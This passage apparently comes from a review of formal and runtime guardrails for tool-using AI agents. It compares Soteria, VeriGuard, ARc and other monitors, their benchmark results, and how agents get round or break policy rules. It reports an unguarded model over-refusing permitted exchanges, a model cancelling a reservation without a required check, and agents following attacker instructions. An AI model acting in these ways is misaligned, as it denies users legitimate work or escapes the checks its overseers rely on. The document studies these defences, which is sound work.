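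The refund rule is an illustration, not one of the 24 airline rules in the tests. Those rules express similar requirements as comparisons. For example, the reservation number in a cancellation must match one from an earlier lookup. Such a comparison also catches an invented identifier if the lookup tool rejects it.

### What happens when the monitor blocks a call

A proof about a plan doesn't help if the agent doesn't follow the plan, so Soteria has a monitor that checks each proposed call against the contracts and policy rules, taking into account the calls already made. This check uses ordinary code, not a solver. After a tool runs, the monitor also checks the result against the postcondition and ends the run if the result violates it, because the proof relied on that postcondition.

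If the agent proposes the cancellation without checking flown status, the monitor blocks the call and returns an instruction to call No-Flown first. The agent also receives the rest of its plan as a flowchart, which Soteria shortens as results arrive. If the customer booked 26 hours ago, Soteria removes the branch that leads to cancellation, leaving only the one that leads to a refusal.

Agent-C's solver establishes that some permitted continuation exists, but the model still has to find it. Soteria gives the model a specific continuation that Dafny has already checked. If the plan has no suitable branch, the agent has to rely on its own reasoning again. For that case, *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) proposes testing the agent's new plan in an isolated environment before it runs, to see whether the alternative steps give the same protection as the original ones.

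The agent may depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rule. If a customer wants to cancel one reservation and also asks about another, the agent can look up the second even though that lookup isn't in the plan. Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only the calls in a fully proven plan. This mode would block the harmless lookup, so it suits procedures where any deviation is unacceptable.

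### Rules about what must happen later

One rule in the tests requires an agent to read a file back after writing it:

∀w: write_file. ∃r: read_file. w ≺ r ∧ w.path = r.path.

This is a liveness property, so a monitor can't enforce it by blocking a call. In one test without guardrails, Gemini 3 Flash had to find the best result among machine-learning experiments. It made two tool calls, one to list the experiments and one to write the answer to `best_experiment.csv`. It didn't look at what the folder already contained or check the file afterwards.

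Dafny can check a plan's later steps before the agent takes the first one. If a plan writes the file on two branches but reads it back on only one, the proof fails, and the planner has to add the missing step. The same check works for any required follow-up that the plan can include, such as the report that Lemkin should have received after the deletion.

The protection is weaker once the agent is running. If the agent skips reading the file, the monitor detects this only when the task ends. That may be early enough for a file but too late for a step that other people depend on. The rule also requires the agent only to read the file, not to notice a mistake in it.

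### Results on three benchmarks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools. They compared it with an agent that had no guardrails and with three other guards. NeMo Guardrails had the agent's own model judge each call against the policy, AgentSpec used a translation of Soteria's rules, and Agent Behavioral Contracts (ABC) checked preconditions and other conditions at run time. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models.

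| Guard | Airline: completed | Airline: safe success | Retail: completed | Retail: safe success | Toolathlon: completed | Toolathlon: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 52.0% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 30.2% | 11.6% |
| NeMo | 70.0% | 54.0% | 43.0% | 38.6% | 20.9% | 9.3% |
| AgentSpec | 62.0% | 56.0% | 44.7% | 37.7% | 27.9% | 9.3% |
| ABC | 56.0% | 50.0% | 35.1% | 29.8% | 20.9% | 4.7% |
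| Soteria | 88.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 18.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria had 100% conformance with all four models on all three benchmarks, while the best result for any other method was 93.0%. As with Agent-C, perfect conformance mostly confirms that the monitor works. (The researchers also corrected some of the rules while they were auditing the results.)

The gain in completed tasks is more impressive. On the airline tasks, Opus safely completed 44 of 50 with Soteria and 28 with AgentSpec, the best alternative. The other guards often reduced safe completions. On the retail tasks, three of the four models had a higher safe success rate with no guard than with NeMo, AgentSpec or ABC. This is better evidence than the verifier-tax study that ordinary blocking can reduce useful work, because these agents completed more tasks without a guard.

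Without a guard, Opus failed many retail tasks because it was too cautious. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one, and it referred 23 customers to a person. In one case, it made eleven tool calls to identify the customer, the order and the product, then gave up without making the exchange. With Soteria, the plan listed the exchange as the next step, and Opus completed it.

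So part of the improvement comes from clear instructions rather than from preventing violations. The other methods received the policy in words but not the library of checked procedures, and every model with adjustable reasoning effort ran at a low setting. Better instructions or more reasoning might have narrowed the gap.

The benchmarks' own scoring would have hidden some of the violations. In one airline run without a guard, GPT-5.4 mini upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it without checking whether the passenger had flown. The benchmark gave full credit because the reservation ended up cancelled. Soteria would have required that check, though its published rules don't forbid the upgrade.

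The main results come from one attempt per task. For GPT-5.4 mini on the airline tasks, the researchers also did five runs with only three retries for the planner. Safe success averaged 50.8% with Soteria and 48.0% with AgentSpec, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria's lead was ten points in the main test, which allowed eight retries. For this smaller model, the advantage over AgentSpec therefore depends on the number of retries or on luck, although AgentSpec still broke a rule in about 9% of tasks. The 32-point lead with Opus is too large for luck to be a likely explanation.

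The comparison omits Agent-C, which would have been the best test of whether a plan helps more than a strong monitor alone.

### The weak result on Toolathlon

On Toolathlon, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a guard and 8 with Soteria. Only 5 of the 13 unguarded completions were free of violations, so Soteria raised the number of safe completions from 5 to 8. Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed fewer tasks with Soteria, while GPT-5.4 mini completed the same number and Gemini 3 Flash one more.

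Whether this is an improvement depends on the rules. Some of Toolathlon's rules prevent serious harm, such as deleting a database table. But the most common violation was writing a file without checking the folder first or reading the file back. An agent can break that rule and still produce a correct file. A user who wants finished files might reasonably prefer 13 completed tasks to 8.

He and colleagues selected these 43 tasks from Toolathlon's 108 because they involve files, documents and the command line. Even the best result was below 20%, so proving the plan did not make up for the models' difficulty with long tasks. Dafny can prove that a plan follows the rules, but not that it will produce what the user wanted.

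### How much the proof contributes

The researchers added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks, starting from an agent that writes a plan nobody checks.

| Version | GPT-5.4 mini: safe success | GPT-5.4 mini: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| Plus proof | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
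| Plus sub-plans | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
| Plus monitor | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

Proof alone added one safe completion in 50 tasks for GPT-5.4 mini and none for Gemini. The monitor added 5 for GPT-5.4 mini and 12 for Gemini. Without the monitor, the agents broke rules in 20% and 42% of tasks, respectively, even with verification and sub-plans, which suggests they often departed from their plans.

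Proof may still be useful, because the measured effect of each addition depends on the order in which they were added. A good plan may be most valuable after the monitor blocks a call, which can't happen without the monitor. The comparison doesn't include an unchecked plan with the monitor. If that did nearly as well as the full system, most users could do without Dafny for rules about forbidden calls, and the proof would matter mainly for liveness rules. AgentSpec, a monitor without a plan, reached 50% and 36%, so combining a plan with a monitor does seem to help, at least for Gemini.

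### Cost

Soteria is expensive in conversations because it writes a new plan after each customer message. With GPT-5.4 mini, it raised the cost per airline task from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents. A fairer measure is the cost per safely completed task, which can be calculated from the published figures. For Opus, the results are:

| Benchmark | Per task, no guard | Per task, Soteria | Per safe success, no guard | Per safe success, Soteria |
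|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | $0.32 | $0.80 | $0.61 | $0.90 |
| Retail | $0.37 | $0.64 | $0.80 | $0.71 |
| Toolathlon | $0.97 | $0.43 | $8.36 | $2.32 |

On Toolathlon, the user makes a single request, so one plan is enough, and it reduces wasted steps. The agent may also take fewer steps because it gives up on some tasks earlier.

The planner typically took 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per message, depending on the model, and up to about 8 seconds in the slowest 1% of cases. Most customers would hardly notice the usual delay. The researchers suggest storing and reusing plans for common requests, which should reduce both cost and waiting time.

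### VeriGuard: proving the checker instead of the plan

GuardAgent has a language model write new checking code for every case. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a model write the code once and verify it before anyone uses it. For a rule such as "administrative staff may not see laboratory results", the process is as follows:

1. A language model writes a Python function that returns "allow" or "deny", and a list of conditions that the function must satisfy.
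2. VeriGuard looks for ambiguities in the rule and asks the user about them. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible reading.
3. It generates tests and has the model correct the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that the function satisfies the conditions for every permitted input. If the proof fails, the model uses the error to revise the code.

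When the agent runs, another language model reads the agent's input and output and fills in the function's arguments, such as the user's role and the databases involved. The proven function then allows or blocks the request based on those arguments. If the model leaves out the laboratory database, the function will allow the request. Soteria's monitor doesn't need a model to fill in the arguments because it reads them directly from the tool call.

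VeriGuard made no errors on GuardAgent's hospital benchmark. On the web benchmark, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of the violations, compared with 80% for GuardAgent with GPT-4. However, about 9% of VeriGuard's denials were wrong, while GuardAgent made no wrong denials.

VeriGuard also reduced successful attacks to zero on Agent Security Bench, where attackers try to take over an agent through its instructions, data or memory. A plain language-model judge did the same, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks under the judge, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard. Formal verification can't explain the security result, because attacks had already fallen to zero before the researchers added that step.

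Miculicich and colleagues ran a separate experiment that suggests where the completed tasks came from. They kept the verified function the same and varied only the response to a violation.

| Response | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Block the action | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Stop the tool call and return no result | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| Name the broken rule and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
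| Stop the tool call, name the rule and ask for a new plan | 0.0% | 63.3% |

With plain blocking, VeriGuard's agent completed about as many tasks as the agent guarded by the judge. Most of the advantage may therefore come from explaining the block, which a developer could add to almost any guardrail without proving anything. Even with the explanation, the agent sometimes carried out the attacker's instructions, so the software also had to stop the call.

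## What the guarantees cover and what they assume

The six kinds of check give different assurances, from a measured error rate to a proof about every branch of a plan. The table compares one example of each.

| Check | What it inspects | When | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model (GuardAgent) | The request and the agent's log | Before an action, or before the answer goes out | Nothing formal, only an error rate on test cases | The model reads the policy and log correctly, and new cases resemble the test cases | Its developers (other teams tested other guard models) |
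| Rules on actions (AgentSpec) | The next tool call, with access to the trace | Before the call | The chosen response follows whenever a rule applies | Someone foresaw the danger, and the predicate detects it | Its developers, and two rival teams that wrote their own rules for it |
| Rules about order (Agent-C) | The next call, the trace and the database | Before the call | No call breaks the formal rules | The database functions are correct, and every action passes through the check | Its developers |
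| Trace monitoring (MonPoly) | A log of events | After the run, in the study | An alarm for every violation of the formula in the log | The log is complete, and the software labels each event correctly | Kekatos and colleagues, with other teams' software and recordings |
| Risk prediction (ProbGuard) | The agent's current abstract state | During the run | With enough recordings, a risk estimate within a stated margin | The agent and its tasks stay the same, and the states capture what matters | Its developers |
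| Proved plan (Soteria) | Every branch of the plan, then each call | Before and during the run | A fully proven plan obeys the rules on every branch, and the monitor blocks calls that break them | The tools keep to their contracts | Its developers |

GuardAgent works from a policy in ordinary language. The other five need formal rules or, in ProbGuard's case, formally defined unsafe states, so they assume that the formal version matches what the company meant. No solver can check that assumption. A containment proof also depends on it, because both policies it compares can contain the same mistake.

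### Why 100% conformance is relative to the rules

Soteria's monitor blocks calls that violate the same contracts and rules that He and colleagues use to score conformance. A working monitor therefore scores 100% even if the agent violates the airline's written policy. Agent-C scores 100% for the same reason.

A monitor that enforces its rules correctly can still score well below 100% when somebody else decides what counts as a violation. AgentSpec enforces whatever rules it has, but it averaged only 82% when Kamath and colleagues scored it against Agent-C's rules. In the MonPoly study, the rules caught about 70% of the attacks, which other researchers had already labelled. Those five rules were very general and the recordings lacked approvals, so the result is not an estimate of how many attacks Agent-C or Soteria would miss.

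People notice a formal rule that is too strict more easily than one that is too loose. An overly strict refund rule blocks permitted refunds, so the agent completes fewer tasks and customers complain. When the rule is too loose, the agent can pay a refund that the policy forbids and the scoring software still marks the run as compliant, so conformance scores miss the mistakes that allow harm.

Even a small error rate per rule can make it likely that at least one rule is wrong when there are many rules. Soteria's airline policy has 24 formal rules. If each had a 98% chance of matching the policy, independently of the others, the chance that all 24 matched would be 0.98²⁴ ≈ 62%.

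The safe success rate is partly protected from this problem, because τ-bench and its successor compare the final database with an expected result that doesn't depend on anyone's formal rules. But that comparison can miss a violation when the agent still reaches the right result, as happened in one of the runs in the Soteria study. A stronger test would have a second team translate the policy without seeing the first team's rules, then score the runs with its own rules. People could also check a sample of traces against the original policy text.

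### Valid syntax, wrong meaning

Companies write policies in ordinary language, and language models are an obvious way to translate them into formulas. The figure researchers quote most often about the quality of such translations comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024). *Planetarium* tests translation into PDDL, a language for planning problems. A PDDL problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. An ordinary planning program can search for a sequence of actions that provably reaches the goal, but the proof is only useful if the file describes the right problem.

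Judging a translation is difficult because many files can describe the same problem. For example, if the goal for three blocks is to have A on B and B on C, then C must be on the table, whether or not the file includes this. The benchmark's software adds all such implied facts, turns both the model's file and the correct one into graphs, and tests whether the graphs have the same structure. Zuo and colleagues prove that this test accepts a file exactly when it describes an equivalent problem.

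GPT-4o wrote files with valid syntax in 96.1% of cases, and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the problem in the text. So about three quarters of the plans a planner could have found would have solved a different problem. According to Dantas and colleagues, the best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%.

The range from 24.8% to 34.2% comes from two models on one benchmark. It covers three toy settings, such as stacking blocks, and its texts describe scenes and goals, not prohibitions. Dantas and colleagues also cite results for temporal logic, where between 44.4% and 86.1% of translations had the right meaning, depending on how the tool resolved ambiguities. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail. The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% is the more lasting lesson,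 because it shows that passing every automatic check is weak evidence that a formula has the right meaning.

### One policy sentence, two formulas

Some sentences have no single correct translation. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, formalises Ryanair's refund policy for a system built by AWS. One sentence in the policy offers passengers a possible refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether those who wait and then take the flight can also get it.

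For an agent with a refund tool, the two readings could become these rules for delay refunds:

A: ∀c: Refund. delay(c.flight) ≥ 5

B: ∀c: Refund. delay(c.flight) ≥ 5 ∧ ¬travelled(c.passenger, c.flight)

Suppose a passenger takes a flight that leaves six hours late and asks for a refund the next day. Under rule A, the agent may pay because the delay is at least five hours. Under rule B, the second condition is false, so a monitor blocks the payment. Agent-C or Soteria could enforce either rule with 100% conformance.

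A solver can find the disagreement if someone has written both versions. As in a containment proof, it looks for a case that satisfies A but not B:

delay ≥ 5 ∧ travelled.

The solver might return an example of a passenger who was delayed five hours and took the flight. An airline manager can judge that example more easily than a formula, but the solver can't determine which reading the airline intended. The policy states explicitly elsewhere that a refund requires not having travelled, so the airline may have left the condition out here on purpose, or may have taken it for granted.

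The same policy also contains exceptions that become contradictions when translated literally. An early sentence denies a refund to anyone who didn't travel although the flight operated. A later section grants a refund to passengers who were denied boarding. A passenger who is denied boarding on a flight that operates fits both rules, so the first draft of the translation made her both ineligible and eligible. People read the later section as an exception, often without noticing the conflict.

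### How AWS compares several translations

The AWS system, called ARc, checks a chatbot's answers about a policy. It doesn't check tool calls, but it needs the same kind of translation. A language model first turns the policy document into variables and logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, the check has three steps:

1. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises P and a conclusion C.
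2. An SMT solver compares the three translations. By default, ARc goes on only if all three agree in meaning, even if they differ in form.
3. The solver tests whether the policy rules and P together imply C. ARc approves the answer only if they do.

In one published example, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, any discount carries a $10 fee, and tax adds 10%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season. The price comes to (37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75, so the chatbot says no. But visitors can buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission. Using them caps the discount at 25%, and with 15 credits the total falls to $35.34. The solver found this combination and ARc withheld approval, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both judged the answer correct.

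An and colleagues tested ARc on 563 questions and answers about public documents, three times each, using rules that nobody had corrected by hand. About a third of the answers were wrong or unsupported. For comparison, the table also includes a panel of three language-model judges that must agree and SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between several generated responses.

| Checker | "Soundness" | Bad answers approved | Good answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
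|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations | 99.4% | 1.8% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three model judges | 98.2% | 5.4% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 21.1% | 86.3% | 10.8% |

An and colleagues use "soundness" to mean the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, whereas in logic a sound system never proves anything false. ARc wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness is 99.4%. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. ARc approved only about one good answer in seven, and about one in 18 of the answers it approved was wrong.

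The researchers defend their measure by saying that a company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how often a request leads to a wrong approval. That is reasonable if a person handles the answers that ARc doesn't approve. But a customer who receives an approved answer has more reason to care how often approved answers are wrong. By that standard, ARc's advantage over the three model judges is small. Of the answers ARc approved, 5.6% were wrong, against 7.6% for the judges, and the judges approved twice as many good answers.

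Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also removed almost half of the correct approvals. It works only on errors that vary between models. If all three models read the sentence about delays as rule A, they will agree, even though the airline may have meant rule B.

ARc can also explain to a chatbot why it withheld approval. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But ARc itself judged the revised answers, so this is another system scoring its own results. In a similar experiment with the public documents, An and colleagues also had other judges assess the final answers. The published figures imply that the panel of model judges rejected about 43% of the answers ARc had approved. The panel also rejects two thirds of good answers, so many of those rejections may have been mistaken,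 and the real error rate is unknown.

### What people have to correct by hand

After several person-hours of corrections to the Ryanair rules, ARc approved 20 of 44 correct statements, up from 11, and none of the 18 incorrect ones, down from 2. The researchers report this as 100% soundness, but with only 18 incorrect statements, the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as about 15%. They had also used around two thirds of the statements while correcting the rules.

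People also corrected and completed the rules that a language model had drafted for Soteria. They checked for completeness only among rules about changes of state, such as writing to a database, that a monitor can enforce from the tool calls. The check excluded clauses about what the agent may tell a customer.

Experts who write the formulas themselves also make mistakes. Kamath and colleagues call Agent-C's refund rule "a faithful formal translation", although it doesn't check that the gift card exists.

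Such gaps are also hard to spot by reading. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to cloud permissions. On the hardest part of the task, 39% of their judgements were right. Accuracy rose to 93% when they had a tool that describes which requests a policy allows. The tool derives an exact description by formal methods and has a language model simplify it. It then compares how many requests each version covers, and shows the exact one if the simplified one isn't accurate enough. Vatsa and colleagues also found that language models explain policies fluently but can't reason about them precisely enough, even when the model's own explanation serves as the specification. So a company gains little assurance by asking a model both to write a rule and to confirm its meaning.

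In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a test that doesn't need a correct answer to compare against. A model formalises a sentence, translates the formula back into English and formalises that English again. A formal tool then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on the Texas transportation code and the Texas parks and wildlife code. A mismatch shows that some step changed the meaning, but a match is weaker evidence, because anything the first formula leaves out can also be missing from the English and the second formula. For example, rule A would be translated as "refund after a delay of five hours", and formalising that would give rule A again.

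*Position* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, argues that better translators will not replace sound checkers. A learned judge sometimes accepts wrong answers, so its assurance is only statistical, whereas a checker such as Lean or Z3 certifies every step it accepts. The paper cites a system that solved 95.08% of miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems, with Lean checking the proofs. The argument is right about proofs, but the theorems in miniF2F are already written in formal language. With a company policy, the translator has to write the statement to be proved, and if that statement is wrong, a sound checker will still certify a valid proof of it.

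### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues rated the certainty of nine main claims in the 38 studies they reviewed, using a system adapted from GRADE, which comes from medical research. Each claim starts at High and drops one level for each of four problems it has: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. The claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed settings, which rests on Agent-C and AgentSpec, drops three levels to Very Low. So do the claims about translation into PDDL, ProbGuard's early warnings and the "verifier tax". In total, seven of the nine claims are rated Very Low and two are rated Moderate.

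The two claims rated Moderate are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on Agent-SafetyBench, a 2024 test with 2,000 cases, and that models write temporal logic with correct syntax more than 90% of the time. Neither claim is about whether a check works. GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low, and both claims would fall to Low by that stricter standard.

A "Very Low" rating means that further studies will probably find substantially different figures, not that the claims are false. The rating applies only to measurements, so the proof that Agent-C never returns a call that breaks its rules doesn't need replication. Replication matters for testing whether the proof's assumptions hold in a real shop and how many tasks the agent completes there.

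Such tests are scarce. In the comparison of the six checks, the developers supplied most of the results. Developers who test their own system usually choose the tasks, write the rules and configure the competing systems. No claim in the review has been independently replicated at several sites. The range of tasks is also narrow, since Agent-C, Soteria and the verifier-tax study all rely on simulated airline and shop customers. In other settings, two newer preprints also find a gap between blocking bad actions and completing tasks safely. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of its tasks while meeting all the safety constraints.

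The review reports weaknesses in how its studies were selected. One person chose them. Three authors screened a repeated search and agreed well with each other, but they found 11 eligible papers that the review had missed, including GuardAgent and AgentGuard. Soteria and the MonPoly study aren't among the 38 studies reviewed either, so none of the ratings covers them.

Some figures in the review also need checking against the original studies. It reports that ProbGuard kept task completion at 80.4%, but the measured rate was 47.74%, which is 80.4% of the agent's rate without a monitor. The review also repeats AgentSpec's claim of preventing over 90% of unsafe executions, although the published counts give 79%. Neither error affects the ratings, but both make the checks look more effective than they were in the experiments.

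### Can a proof cover the open world?

All the guarantees so far concern events inside software, such as tool calls and database records. Researchers disagree about whether formal guarantees can also cover an AI system's effects on the outside world.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building a safety guarantee from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

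The case for this approach is better than it may sound, because a proof doesn't need an exact model. It needs one that includes everything that could really happen, even if it also includes much that couldn't. Take a delivery robot that moves at 2 metres per second and must stop before it reaches a person standing 5 metres away. Suppose it reacts within half a second, and its brakes slow it by at least 1 m/s² on any floor in the building. It then needs at most

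2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 3 metres.

It was enough to know the worst-case grip of the floor tiles, without predicting the grip of each one. Agent-C's proof likewise allows the language model to propose any call, so it needs no theory of how the model chooses its calls. Where the worst case is too pessimistic to be useful, a world model can include probabilities, and the guarantee becomes an upper limit on risk.

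Andrew Dickson gives the opposing view in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols and that people can't model or measure the physical world well enough to obtain strong guarantees about it. The delivery robot has this problem. If someone spills oil and its brakes manage only 0.3 m/s², it needs almost 8 metres to stop. The proof was correct, but its assumption about braking was false. The developers could add oil to the model and limit the robot to about 1.6 m/s, though it would then make fewer deliveries. For many dangers, no such limit is known. An agent that sends emails, for example, might persuade somebody to do something harmful. Developers could safely assume that readers may react in any way, but then almost no email could be proved safe, and nobody has a narrower model of readers that is known to be true.

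Several results in this field support the critics. ProbGuard's guarantee doesn't cover a poor choice of abstract states, even in a simulated kitchen. GPT-4o misdescribed most problems in settings as simple as stacking blocks. Even an accurate model may be too large to check. Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handle plans of only 5 to 30 actions. When several agents remember everything but have only partial information about each other, no algorithm can decide in every case what a group of them could bring about together.

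Defenders can reply that an approximate model with stated assumptions is better than none, because other people can inspect and monitor the assumptions. For example, a robot could slow down when a sensor detects poor grip, before the proof stops applying. Defenders can also point out that world models are far more accurate for software, because people designed it. Moon and Varshney's proof about enforcement software, which holds for any action an AI model might produce, is a recent success in this area.

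Some of the research has moved in that direction. The newsletter *Guaranteed Safe AI* became more explicitly about AI security in late 2025, according to *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025). An earlier issue, *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), reports progress in automating proofs. One tool, Cobblestone, proved up to 58% of the theorems in a test when given outside help such as useful intermediate results. The same issue warns that current investment in formal methods won't improve AI security by default, because somebody has to apply the new tools to security problems. Automating proofs also doesn't resolve Dickson's main objection, since it doesn't make a world model more accurate.

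The defenders have working examples for software. They also have a sound method for effects on people and the physical world where engineers know reliable limits, but they have little so far where those limits are unknown.

### Layers and limited permissions

Companies that deploy agents now need safeguards before this dispute is settled. Dantas and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect checks. A probabilistic monitor could give early warnings, hard blocks could stop the most serious and clear-cut violations, and a person could approve high-stakes decisions. They also advise companies to review, test and keep versions of their formal rules, as they do with program code. Google similarly recommends checking AI-written policies with both tests and proofs.

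NVIDIA's OpenShell also keeps the real passwords and access keys away from the agent. A separate supervisor inserts them into a request only after the request passes the policy checks, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the keys and use them elsewhere. An agent that runs into a restriction can propose a policy change, but the user has final approval.

This approach is appealing because no single part has to be perfect, and a limit on permissions works even if every judgement about the agent's behaviour is wrong. There is some evidence that layers help. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a detector for manipulated prompts, an audit of the agent's reasoning and a scan of the code it writes. According to Dantas and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo by 90%, to 1.75%.

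That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, 40 attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. Supporters of formal guarantees can fairly object that nobody can bound the risk these layers leave, particularly against an attacker who adapts to them. Dantas and colleagues found no systematic tests in which attackers target the whole chain of checks. False alarms also add up across layers. Three independent checks that each wrongly stop 2% of tasks would together wrongly stop almost 6%.

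Layers can also fail together if they rely on the same misreading of a policy. If a company's policy means rule B but its staff read it as rule A, then the guard model's instructions, the formal rule and the person who approves refunds may all allow a payment to the passenger who took her delayed flight. A fourth check based on the same reading wouldn't help. A daily limit on the agent's refund account would at least cap the loss until someone noticed, however the policy was read.
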